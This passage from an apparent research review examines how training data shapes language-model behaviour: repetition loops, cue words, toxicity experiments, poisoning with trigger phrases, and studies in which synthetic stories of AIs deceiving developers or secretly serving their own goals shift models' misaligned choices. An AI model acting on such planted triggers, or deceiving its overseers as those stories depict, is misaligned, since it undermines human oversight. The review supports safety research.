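They sorted each of five datasets by this repetition score, split it into six parts with equal word counts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Within every dataset, models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text. With greedy decoding, the output was more than ten times as repetitive as the data. Sorting can't isolate the effect of repetition, however, because a repetitive court opinion probably differs from other court opinions in other ways too.

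The second experiment used all of the data but hid each repeated phrase from the model's attention with a probability of 60% during training. On Wikipedia text, this cut the rep-2 of the output from 47.1% to 9.8%, while hiding an equal number of random words cut it only to 38.3%. Human text in the same test scored 3.6%. Perplexity on real text rose from 22.0 to 28.3, because repeats are useful for prediction.

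These results help to explain why models loop although looping web pages are rare. The repetition they learn from is mostly ordinary. Li and colleagues classified 300 repeats in Wikipedia text and found that nearly half were grammatical, such as a second "of the". About a quarter were words tied to the subject, such as "generals" in an article about generals, and the rest came from the limited number of ways to say a thing. Deleting pages that repeat themselves endlessly leaves these ordinary repeats in the corpus, so a model still learns, correctly, to predict them.

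Other researchers attribute repetition to the training objective, which scores one token at a time and so never penalises a passage for repeating itself. One method that discourages words already present in the context reduced rep-2 from 47.1% to 12.5%. Li and colleagues argue that it works because many of those words are repeats. When they applied it only to repeats, which made up 19% of the words, rep-2 was 17.5%, compared with 23.0% when they applied it to the same number of random words. Repeats matter more, but targeting random words still achieved 70% of the full reduction, so this result supports their view much less strongly than the attention experiment does.

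Decoding is the other common explanation for loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to reason at length. One small model looped in 30% of its answers to competition mathematics with greedy decoding, while the larger model that had written its training examples looped in only 4%. At higher temperatures the loops largely disappeared. The small model was therefore not simply copying loops from its data.

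Their explanation is that a model may learn that the text should move on without learning how. Suppose the training text takes a useful next step 70% of the time and restates something 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the useful step from four other possible steps, it gives each of the five a 14% probability. Restating, at 30%, is then the most likely choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time, even though the model's overall split between moving on and restating matches the data exactly.

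Pipis and colleagues point out that a model becomes more confident in a repetition with every repeat. At temperature 1, ten restatements in a row are therefore more likely than if each choice were independent, when their probability would be about six in a million. This may help explain the loops that Kwon and Zou found at temperature 1, although post-training and top-p sampling may also have contributed.

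The network matters as well. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) gave 17 models random pairs of tokens, took the most likely next token, kept only the latest two tokens as context, and repeated. With the smaller of two Pythia models, 43% of runs ended in a single token repeating forever, compared with 5% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, although both had trained on the same corpus, the Pile. A Pythia model trained on a deduplicated Pile behaved much like its counterpart trained on the full Pile (43% against 46%). The five larger or smaller models from the same two families all reached a line break most often, but the Pythia models then kept repeating it, while the GPT-Neo models continued to other tokens.

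Two tokens are very little context, and with sixteen the effect vanished in four of six models, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary text. They do show that the corpus alone doesn't determine whether a model gets stuck. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, attribute loops to the data, the objective, the network and the decoding method acting together. That fits the evidence better than any single cause, with models learning to repeat from ordinary repetition in their training text and low temperature turning that tendency into a loop.

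### Opening words as cues

In Barmina and colleagues' samples, a single common word after the start marker stopped OLMo 3 from writing mostly code. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (October 2026) trace this kind of effect to particular training documents in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They gave the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model mathematics problems and supplied the first two tokens of its answer: a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay". Accuracy rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning to solve such problems.

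Starting an answer with "Okay" raises OLMo 3's score above its usual 42%, even though the word contains no mathematics or instruction. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces (worked solutions that a language model wrote while thinking aloud) in OLMo 3's midtraining data. After this opening, OLMo 3 checks its work and corrects itself, as in the traces. Length alone doesn't explain the gain, because some other openings led to answers twice as long that scored below 42%.

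The mixture account explains the size of the effect quite well. Suppose that reasoning traces make up 1% of the documents and that one in a thousand of the other documents opens with "Okay". A trace is then 830 times as likely as another document to open with "Okay", and seeing that opening raises the probability that the document is a trace from 1% to 89%.

Wang and colleagues then trained a checkpoint from before midtraining on 10 billion tokens, with and without edits to the data. The first edit replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The second kept that change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents.

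| Midtraining data | Opening supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | "Chicken" | 2.4% |
| "okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Chicken" | 37.2% |
| "okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Okay" | 38.3% |
| The same, with "Question:" labels replaced by "Okay," | "Okay" | 0.2% |

The first edit turned an irrelevant word, "Chicken", into a cue for reasoning. It left the number of reasoning traces unchanged, and an audit by subject would hardly detect it. Without the edit, the model responded to "Chicken" by abandoning one of the problems and inventing another about chicken nuggets. The second edit made "Okay" a cue for writing a new question instead of solving the one given. The researchers produced this behavioural drift by changing a label. They measured accuracy and the most likely next words and did not count changes of subject, but accuracy was 0.2%, so writing a new question was almost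 certainly the model's usual response.

"Okay" still worked after the first edit removed it from the midtraining data, because the model had learned the association before midtraining. But the probability that the model itself would write "Okay" after the full stop and line breaks fell from 15% to about one in two million. DFM Decoder's Danish training likewise changed how the model began its text more than what it could do.

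Instructions can work by association too. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, the model answered 17% of questions correctly when told to "Think duck duck goose", up from 6%. When told to "Think step by step", it answered 15% correctly.

Cues become less effective later in a text. Starting the first or second paragraph with "Okay" nearly doubled accuracy, but starting any of the third to sixth paragraphs with it lowered accuracy. The effect also varies between models, and Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama 3.1 8B. OLMo 3 may be an extreme case, because synthetic traces start the same way far more often than human writing does. The same openings also changed which requests the model refused, so the effect extends beyond mathematics.

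Headings in ordinary books have a similar but milder effect. When Freeburg deleted them, five base models predicted the prose that followed less well. Changing only a heading's formatting made no difference.

### A theory of spontaneous topic changes

All of these cues come from outside the model's own text. A harder case is a model that changes subject without a cue. *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) proves some results about this case for a very simple model with one layer of attention.

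They define a topic as a set of graphs, one for each possible last token of an input, that determine which tokens take priority over others. In each graph, arrows run from the correct next token to the tokens in the input. A token ranks above another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second but not back. If paths lead both ways, the two tokens rank equally.

One model is trained on topic A and another on topics A and B, and both receive an input from A. The second model keeps the topic if its next token is among the first model's top choices. The input is ambiguous if those top choices tie with other tokens. Otherwise, the second model has changed the topic.

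Learning B never reverses A's order of priority, though it can turn a strict ranking into a tie. The main result is that the topic can change only if some lower-priority token occurs more often in the input than each of the top-priority ones, because attention adds up over occurrences. If a top-priority token occurs once with an attention weight of 0.4, and a lower-priority token occurs three times with a weight of 0.2 each, the lower-priority token has the larger total, 0.6 to 0.4.

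Another theorem shows that the chance of a topic change approaches zero as the input grows, if the tokens are independent random draws and every top-priority token is more likely to be drawn than any lower-priority token. Greater overlap between topics doesn't make the necessary condition easier to meet. In simulations with a vocabulary of ten tokens, 99.98% of 85,000 test inputs agreed with the main result.

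The theory applies only partly to real models. It assumes that the correct next token always appears in the input, and its simple model can choose only tokens from that input. The model could not switch from a soup recipe to football unless the recipe had mentioned football. The theory's predictions also assume greedy decoding, whereas a real model sampling at temperature 1 without a prompt can draw an unlikely token and change topic.

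Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez looked for the same patterns in four chat models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They gave each model the start of a scientific abstract, once with excerpts from the same paper and once with excerpts from both that paper and an unrelated one, and compared the two continuations. The more of the abstract the prompt included, the more alike the continuations were. This result is consistent with the theorem, but a longer prompt narrows down the continuation anyway. The experiment also tests whether irrelevant excerpts distract an assistant, and it didn't include base models or count topic changes.

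The long-input theorem's assumption of independent draws is the most serious obstacle to applying it to drift. A model writing freely adds each word to its input, so a minor word that happens to appear twice becomes more likely to appear a third time. By the theory's main result, this repetition can make a minor word outnumber the important ones.

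## Experiments that change the amount of toxic text

The most direct way to test whether toxic text in a corpus causes toxic output is to train the same model several times, varying only the amount of toxic text. Any difference in output that is too large to be chance must then come from the toxic text.

### What to hold fixed

Researchers who change the amount of toxic text in a corpus can hold either the amount of clean text or the total fixed, but not both. Suppose a corpus has 20 billion clean tokens. Adding 2 billion toxic tokens makes it 10% larger, so the model also trains for longer. Replacing 2 billion clean tokens with toxic ones keeps the total at 20 billion but leaves less clean text to learn from. Researchers therefore need a second comparison to find out whether the amount of text affects the results.

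Trhlik and colleagues ran such a comparison on the BabyLM corpus. Deleting its toxic sentences made their model less biased towards stereotypes and slightly worse at language tests. Deleting as many non-toxic sentences hurt the test scores just as much but reduced bias by less. The scores therefore fell because the model had less text to learn from, but at least part of the drop in bias came from removing toxic text in particular. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases. The researchers used small models that fill in missing words, and didn't measure how much toxic text these models write.

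Repetition is another possible confounder. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tested whether ending pretraining on 500 million tokens of safety text helps a model keep refusing harmful requests after later training. The safety corpus had only 219 million tokens, so training went through it more than twice. A single pass preserved at least 71% of the benefit on each of three tests, so most of the benefit did not depend on repetition.

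Suzuki and colleagues could partly tell apart models that differed only in random seed, so if an experiment trains only one model for each amount of toxic text, the differences between its models may be due to chance.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-1B, a model of about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4. They added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The reported share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models with different seeds at each step. The total training data grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the highest share was nearer 22% than 25%.

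The models continued 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements, some hateful and some harmless, about 13 demographic groups. Perspective scored the continuations, here on a scale from 0 to 100. On ToxiGen, toxicity rose as the share of 4chan text increased from 0% to 20%. Li and colleagues chart the score at each step but give exact numbers for only two. At 0%, the model scored 41.4 on ToxiGen and 31.2 on RealToxicityPrompts. At 10%, it scored 49.5 and 46.1.

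Longer training is unlikely to explain these increases, since the 10% model trained on only about a tenth more text. Li and colleagues compared models after equal numbers of tokens, but only on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%, so the 4chan text did little harm on that test.

Output toxicity rose much less than the toxic share of the training data. Mendu and colleagues' audit flagged 2.1% of C4 as toxic. If 4chan is almost entirely toxic, as Li and colleagues assume, making it 10% of the corpus raises the toxic share about sixfold. Output toxicity rose by only half on RealToxicityPrompts and by a fifth on ToxiGen.

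The mixture account offers a partial explanation. Half a sentence from a news article is much less likely to appear on 4chan than on the rest of the web, so the model is unlikely to continue it as a 4chan post. The account predicts that about 10% of unprompted samples will be 4chan text, or more if 4chan's documents are shorter than web pages. Li and colleagues didn't sample without a prompt, so this prediction is untested.

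### Toxicity that is easier to remove

Li and colleagues tried to make the models less toxic. One method was to add an instruction to be respectful. Another, called steering, changes the model's internal activity as it writes. The researchers found the 30 attention heads whose activity best separated toxic from harmless text and shifted that activity away from the toxic side.

They also tried two ordinary post-training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and loss on ordinary web text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting that text.

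| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
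| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model with 4chan data was more toxic than the model without it before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. But more 4chan data didn't always help. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose at higher percentages. With DPO, toxicity was 13.0 at 10%, 13.2 at 15% and 16.0 at 20%.

The DPO result matters most in practice because developers commonly use DPO or similar methods to make assistants. The benefit was much smaller with supervised fine-tuning, and a two-point difference could be chance, given only two seeds per mix and no error margins. DPO also lowered the clean model's toxicity by only 5%, which is unusually little. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Meta's post-training cut Llama 3.1 8B's toxicity on harmless prompts by almost nine-tenths. Post-training that strong would leave much less toxicity for toxic pretraining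 data to help reduce.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts that a program had optimised to draw out harmful answers, which tests what the models can be made to write. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

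*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering out dangerous knowledge, notes that another group found that harmful training data sometimes led to safer models. By contrast, *IF-GUIDE* finds the tokens that contribute most to toxicity and suppresses their effect during training, which reduced toxicity by up to a factor of three compared with methods such as DPO. A developer could therefore get low toxicity either by including harmful data or by suppressing its effect, but no experiment has compared the two approaches on the same model.

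### The entanglement argument

Li and colleagues explain their result by how a network stores concepts. A network can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here each *v* is a direction of length one. The overlap is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions along the same line. If the directions for toxicity and medicine have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from medicine, and the model gets worse at writing about health.

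Li and colleagues argue that a model represents rare concepts less separately from other concepts. In a toy experiment, they trained tiny networks with four dimensions on twelve patterns and varied how often some of the patterns occurred. When those patterns were rare, they were more entangled than the others. As they became more common, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8. If the same holds for toxicity, a model trained on more toxic text should be easier to steer without side effects.

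For OLMo-1B, the evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell toxic from harmless text using only a model's internal activity. Li and colleagues trained one for each of the model's 384 attention heads, using 8,960 labelled ToxiGen texts. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained with none. The 4chan model also had more heads with high accuracy, which matters more for steering because steering uses only the best heads.

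A more accurate probe shows that a model separates toxic from harmless text better, but not that its toxic direction overlaps less with others. Li and colleagues measured that overlap only in the toy networks. The loss figures are closer to a test of it. The theory predicts that steering will raise the loss less for the 4chan model, but strong steering raised it by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the same steering setting may change one model's activity more than the other's.

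Comparing the models at similar losses is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model (loss 2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (loss 2.88) gave almost the same toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, 14.3 and 13.3. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model scored much lower, at 8.2 compared with 19.8, though this may be partly because the texts for the probes also came from ToxiGen. With weak steering, the 4chan model also had a slight advantage on RealToxicityPrompts, matching the clean model's medium-steering score at a lower loss.

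After DPO, the 4chan model was much less toxic than the clean model, which suggests that it had learned something more general about toxicity than how to imitate 4chan. If the treatments had only taught it to stop imitating 4chan, it should have ended up about as toxic as the clean model, because both were trained on the same C4 text. The entanglement theory is one possible explanation of what it learned, but so far there is little evidence for it in a real language model. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a larger model or a less extreme source than 4chan.

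### Taking toxic text out

Earlier experiments removed toxic text instead of adding it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For some models, they removed documents from C4 that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective. Their version of C4 still contained the pages that are normally excluded using Google's obscenity list. They measured toxic output on three sets of prompts and fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text.

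| Text removed from C4 | Toxic output on non-toxic prompts | Change in toxic output, three tests | Change in recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic 7.8% | 49.6% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| None | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Most toxic 2.3% | 41.9% | 0 | −0.7% |
| Most toxic 5.1% | 40.3% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Most toxic 14.2% | 34.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Most toxic 24.2% | 30.0% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Most toxic 39.2% | 19.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

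Removing the most toxic text had no effect on toxic output, perhaps because so much moderately toxic text remained. Larger cuts steadily reduced toxic output but also made the models worse at recognising toxicity. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that their models got better at detecting toxic statements as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose.

The percentages of text removed are probably shares of tokens, because the obscenity list removed 21% of Longpre and colleagues' data, which matches the share of tokens Dodge and colleagues reported. Their figure for documents was much smaller. Highly toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average, so the most toxic 24.2% of the text is perhaps a tenth of the documents.

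Each cut also made the corpus smaller, but that doesn't explain the results. In similar experiments on the Pile, removing the academic papers, 13% of the corpus, lowered toxic output by 1.2%, while a toxicity filter that removed only 9% lowered it by 18.1%.

Quality filters, by contrast, increased toxic output. Longpre and colleagues removed between 9% and 54% of C4 using a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia and books, and toxic output rose by 7% to 11%. In most cases, the models also became slightly better at recognising toxicity. The rise in toxic output may be smaller, because the paper reports two slightly different sets of scores for unfiltered C4, and measured against the other set the rise is only 3% to 6%.

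One likely reason for the rise is that well-written text can be quite toxic. Books scored high for quality but also had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in the Pile. Removing them lowered toxic output by 6.2%, while removing Wikipedia, only 2% of the data, raised it by 4.2%. This explanation is incomplete, because removing the highest-quality text from C4 also raised toxic output, by 9.7%.

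### Toxic output from a filtered corpus

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 with three strengths of filter, using the same number of training steps each time. Unlike Li and colleagues, they also sampled with no prompt. The last column gives the equivalent rate per passage.

| Highest Perspective score allowed | Documents kept | At least one toxic passage in 25 | Rate per passage |
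|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 16% | 0.70% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 0.38% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 0.47% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 0.16% |

The model trained without a filter wrote toxic passages about as often as the mixture account predicts, given that Perspective rated 0.6% of C4's documents as toxic. The models trained on filtered data are harder to explain, because they wrote passages that scored 0.5 or more even though none of their training documents scored above 0.2.

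Part of the explanation may be that Perspective scored whole documents in the corpus but only 20 tokens of output. A rude sentence in a long, polite article barely affects the article's score. Welbl and colleagues also point out that cutting a passage at 20 tokens can split a word and leave a fragment that looks like an obscenity. People disagreed with Perspective's high scores more often when they read output from the strongly detoxified models, so some of the remaining high scores were probably false alarms.

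The unprompted rate rose slightly between the second and third rows, although the filter was stricter. With non-toxic prompts, the rate fell at every step, from 44% to 28%, 20% and 17%. The table reports only one model per threshold, so the unprompted increase may be due to variation between training runs.

### A short burst of training at the end

Training a finished model further takes much less computation than training a new one, and even a small set of documents can greatly change how often the model writes toxic text. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues further trained two copies of GPT-2, one on nontoxic documents and the other on toxic ones. Each copy was trained three times on its set of about 152,000 documents, which was only about 2% as large as GPT-2's original corpus. The chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 unprompted samples fell from 33% to 9% for the copy trained on nontoxic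 documents and rose to 93% for the copy trained on toxic ones.

Additional training alone didn't cause the change. Gehman and colleagues trained another copy on a random sample of documents, each labeled toxic or non-toxic. Even when they started its output with the non-toxic label, the chance of toxic output fell only to 26%. Training on toxic documents also did little damage to GPT-2's general ability. Its perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 18.0 to 18.5, about the same as after training on clean documents.

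As with the model that switched to Danish, the data used last had far more influence than its share of all training would suggest. The 2020 experiment therefore shows that toxic text can cause toxic output, but it provides little evidence about how the same 152,000 documents would affect a model if they were scattered through a corpus of eight million.

### The shape of the curve

The mixture account predicts that doubling the share of toxic documents should double the share of toxic output in unprompted samples. With a prompt, the predicted relationship is not proportional. If a prompt is ten times as likely in toxic documents as in others, toxic document shares of 2%, 4% and 10% should produce toxic continuations 17%, 29% and 53% of the time.

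A proper test of whether toxic output rises in proportion to the toxic share of the training data would measure unprompted output at five or six shares, with several runs at each. None of these experiments did that. A rough comparison of two corpora suggests the relationship isn't proportional. GPT-2's corpus had about seven times the toxic share of C4 (4.3% compared with 0.6%), but GPT-2 wrote toxic passages only about 2.3 times as often as Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model, which was trained on C4. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

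Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured a related curve with more care. They trained models on text with an increasing share of corrupted tokens, and compared each with a clean model of the same design, token budget and training schedule. The damage, measured as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, approximately followed a power law:

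$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here ε is the corrupted share. Doubling this share doubles the damage if *a* is 1 and quadruples it if *a* is 2. Simple theories predict 2, because a well-trained model is near a minimum of the loss, where small changes to the model barely raise the loss. In the experiments, *a* was not a whole number and varied with the model's size and the length of training, so a single curve may not fit all models. The experiments measured lost ability, not toxic output, which could follow a different curve.

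How behaviour changes with the share of harmful data also depends on how researchers measure it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned an assistant on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. When the model answered directly, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose, but when it reasoned first, its answers hardly changed until the share reached 90%. The experiment varied post-training data, but a test of pretraining data could mislead in the same way if it used only one kind of prompt.

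### Share or number of documents

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the share of toxic text and the number of toxic documents rose together, so researchers can't tell from it which one matters. To separate them, they have to vary the amount of clean text as well. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using documents planted to give a model a hidden behaviour. They found that the number of planted documents predicted the effect, rather than their share. A few hundred were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

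A few hundred abusive pages aren't enough to make a model abusive, or every model trained on C4 would be abusive nearly all the time. C4 has about 365 million documents, and at the 2.1% rate in Mendu and colleagues' audit, more than seven million of them are toxic.

The planted behaviour differs from spontaneous drift because it appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The mixture account explains why the number of clean documents matters so little in this case. If the phrase occurs only in the planted documents, a prompt containing it could have come only from them, however small their share. The model needs only enough examples to learn the association. Spontaneous drift starts from ordinary openings, which also occur in a huge number of harmless documents. Both the harmless and the toxic documents influence the continuation, so the toxic share should matter.

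Adding clean data can strengthen a triggered behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning two models on 600 poisoned examples and a varying number of clean ones. With up to 1,000 clean examples, the models showed the triggered behaviour at most 8.3% of the time on average. With 20,000, they showed it more than 70% of the time, although the poisoned share had fallen to 3%. Only clean examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones had this effect, presumably because the contrast taught the models which cue should trigger the behaviour.

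For harmful behaviour without a trigger, the closest evidence suggests that the share of harmful examples in the training data matters more than their number. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) studied how fine-tuning on harmful answers changes a model's weights. The trace in the weights varied with the share of harmful examples even when their number was fixed, and overall it tracked the share more closely than the number. However, this evidence comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining, and a trace in the weights isn't the same as harmful output.

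Three pretraining runs would largely answer whether the share or the number of toxic documents determines how often a base model writes toxic text. The first would use 20 billion tokens, 1 billion of them toxic. The second and third would each use 40 billion tokens, with 1 billion and 2 billion toxic, respectively. The first and third models should write toxic text equally often if the share matters, and the first and second should if the number matters.

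## Experiments with text about AI systems

Researchers have also varied how much text about AI a corpus contains. The web has many stories in which a computer turns on its crew, and many essays warning that future systems may deceive their developers. A base model learns to continue both, so if a prompt casts it as an AI, it may predict that this AI will act like the ones in the corpus, and write that behaviour. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing aims that a system's developers don't want, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

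The hypothesis applies the mixture account to a character. The words "You are an AI" are a cue, much as "Okay" was for OLMo 3. What the model writes should then depend on how AIs behave in the documents that fit the cue, even if those documents are a tiny part of the corpus.

### Fifteen million invented documents

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on the unfiltered corpus. For another, they removed text about AI using a deliberately broad word list, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The list flagged any page that named OpenAI or HAL 9000, and any page with both a word like "robot" and a word like "kills". They replaced the removed text with second copies of other documents from the corpus.

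The remaining models were trained on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each question describes a dilemma and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. For each question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar position takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents imitate news stories, research papers, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. In the main experiment, either the aligned or the misaligned documents made up about 1% of the training data, or 5.5 billion tokens.

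The test used the same 2,671 questions, plus 1,503 textbook-based questions that had no matching documents. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The prompt begins "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", lists the two options and stops where the letter of the answer should come. Tice and colleagues asked every question in eight ways, using four formats and both orders of the options. The misalignment score is the percentage of misaligned choices.

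| Change to the training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% |
| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Misbehaving AIs added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 46.8% |
| Misbehaving AIs added after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% |
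| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% |
| Well-behaved AIs added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% |
| Well-behaved AIs added after midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs throughout training cut the score from 45% to 9%, far more than removing text about AI did. The score on the textbook questions fell just as steeply. The removal result is still important because it is the only one that concerns text written by people. It suggests that ordinary web text about AI makes models choose the misaligned option more often, although the broad word list used to remove that text also removed many harmless pages about software, biology and the military.

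Random guessing would score 50%. The ordinary model's 45% is not far from that, and the 51% after adding misbehaving AIs throughout training is not evidence that the model favours misbehaviour. That model scored the same as the ordinary one on the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples cause bad choices comes mainly from the two models trained on them late, which scored well above 50% on both sets of questions.

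The mixture account predicts much more symmetrical results. Suppose the web has 200 documents that resemble a given dilemma, and the AI misbehaves in 90 of them (45%). Adding 2,815 documents with good behaviour would lower that share to 3%, and adding 2,780 with bad behaviour would raise it to 96%. The good documents had roughly the predicted effect, but the bad ones had a much smaller effect than predicted. One possible reason is the test's multiple-choice format. Midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, and a model that has learned to pick correct exam answers may favour the more respectable option, whatever it has read about AIs.

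The timing results are also puzzling. Models trained on the documents only during midtraining saw a tenth as many as models trained on them throughout, but the documents made up the same 1% of midtraining data for both. If only the last phase mattered, as it nearly did for DFM Decoder's Danish, the two schedules should give equal scores. The scores were close for good behaviour (9% and 6%) but not for bad behaviour (51% and 67%). Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this. They trained one model per condition, so chance differences between training runs may be part of the reason. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that inserting text early shaped a model's values more than inserting it late, but they added written reflections to existing documents and tested only post-trained models.

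### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by DPO. The last column of the table shows the models' scores when they were told "You are an AI assistant." The ordinary model scored 41% and the model trained throughout on text about well-behaved AIs scored 12%, a gap only a little smaller than before post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the scores were 34% and 9%.

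This is a weak test of whether the effect would persist if a company trained hard against such behaviour. The safety examples in the post-training data were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, not deception or seeking power, and they barely changed the ordinary model's score. OLMo 3 7B, a public assistant of about the same size, scored 14% on the same test without any of these documents.

The model given documents about misbehaving AIs throughout training ended up at 27%, better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues compare this with the finding that training on 4chan text made a model easier to detoxify. But the models given such documents about AIs late in training ended up worse than the ordinary model, so the benefit isn't general.

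### From a letter to free text

All these scores come from a prompt that assigns the role of an AI, describes a dilemma and supplies both actions. A base model with no prompt has to arrive at all of this by itself. The chance that it does so and misbehaves is a product:

$$P(\text{misbehaving AI speaks}) = P(\text{an AI speaks}) \times P(\text{it misbehaves} \mid \text{an AI speaks})$$

The test measures only the second factor, which is how often the AI misbehaves when a model writes in an AI's voice. Suppose a model writes in that voice in one of every 1,000 unprompted texts. If the second factor fell from 45% to 9%, the expected number of misbehaving AIs in 10,000 samples would fall from 4.5 to 0.9, and a researcher could easily miss the difference. The second factor would probably also be lower in unprompted text than in the test, because most things an AI might say involve no dilemma.

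The synthetic documents should still affect unprompted text, because some samples will resemble them. They made up 1% of the training data, so they should account for very roughly 1% of samples. For the models trained on them after midtraining, where they made up half of the last billion tokens, the Danish case suggests a far larger share. These samples would be mock news stories and film summaries about AIs. Writing a story about an AI that deceives its developers is not an attempt to deceive anyone, so a count of such stories would be weak evidence of how the model acts when it speaks for itself. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could sample them from the start marker, but no such samples seem to have been published.

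### Machines that speak and a machine speaking

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) measured how often base models play the role of an AI. The paper is mainly about whether a chatbot's statements about its own mind count as evidence, and it traces where those statements come from. Šekrst counted phrases in the Pile, a version of the web-based corpus Dolma, and the two collections used to post-train OLMo 2, one of example conversations and the other of pairs of better and worse answers.

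| Occurrences per billion tokens | Pile | Dolma | Example conversations | Answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The phrase "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. It occurs about 730 times in Dolma and about 1,700 times in the example conversations, although Dolma is about 4,000 times larger than the conversations.

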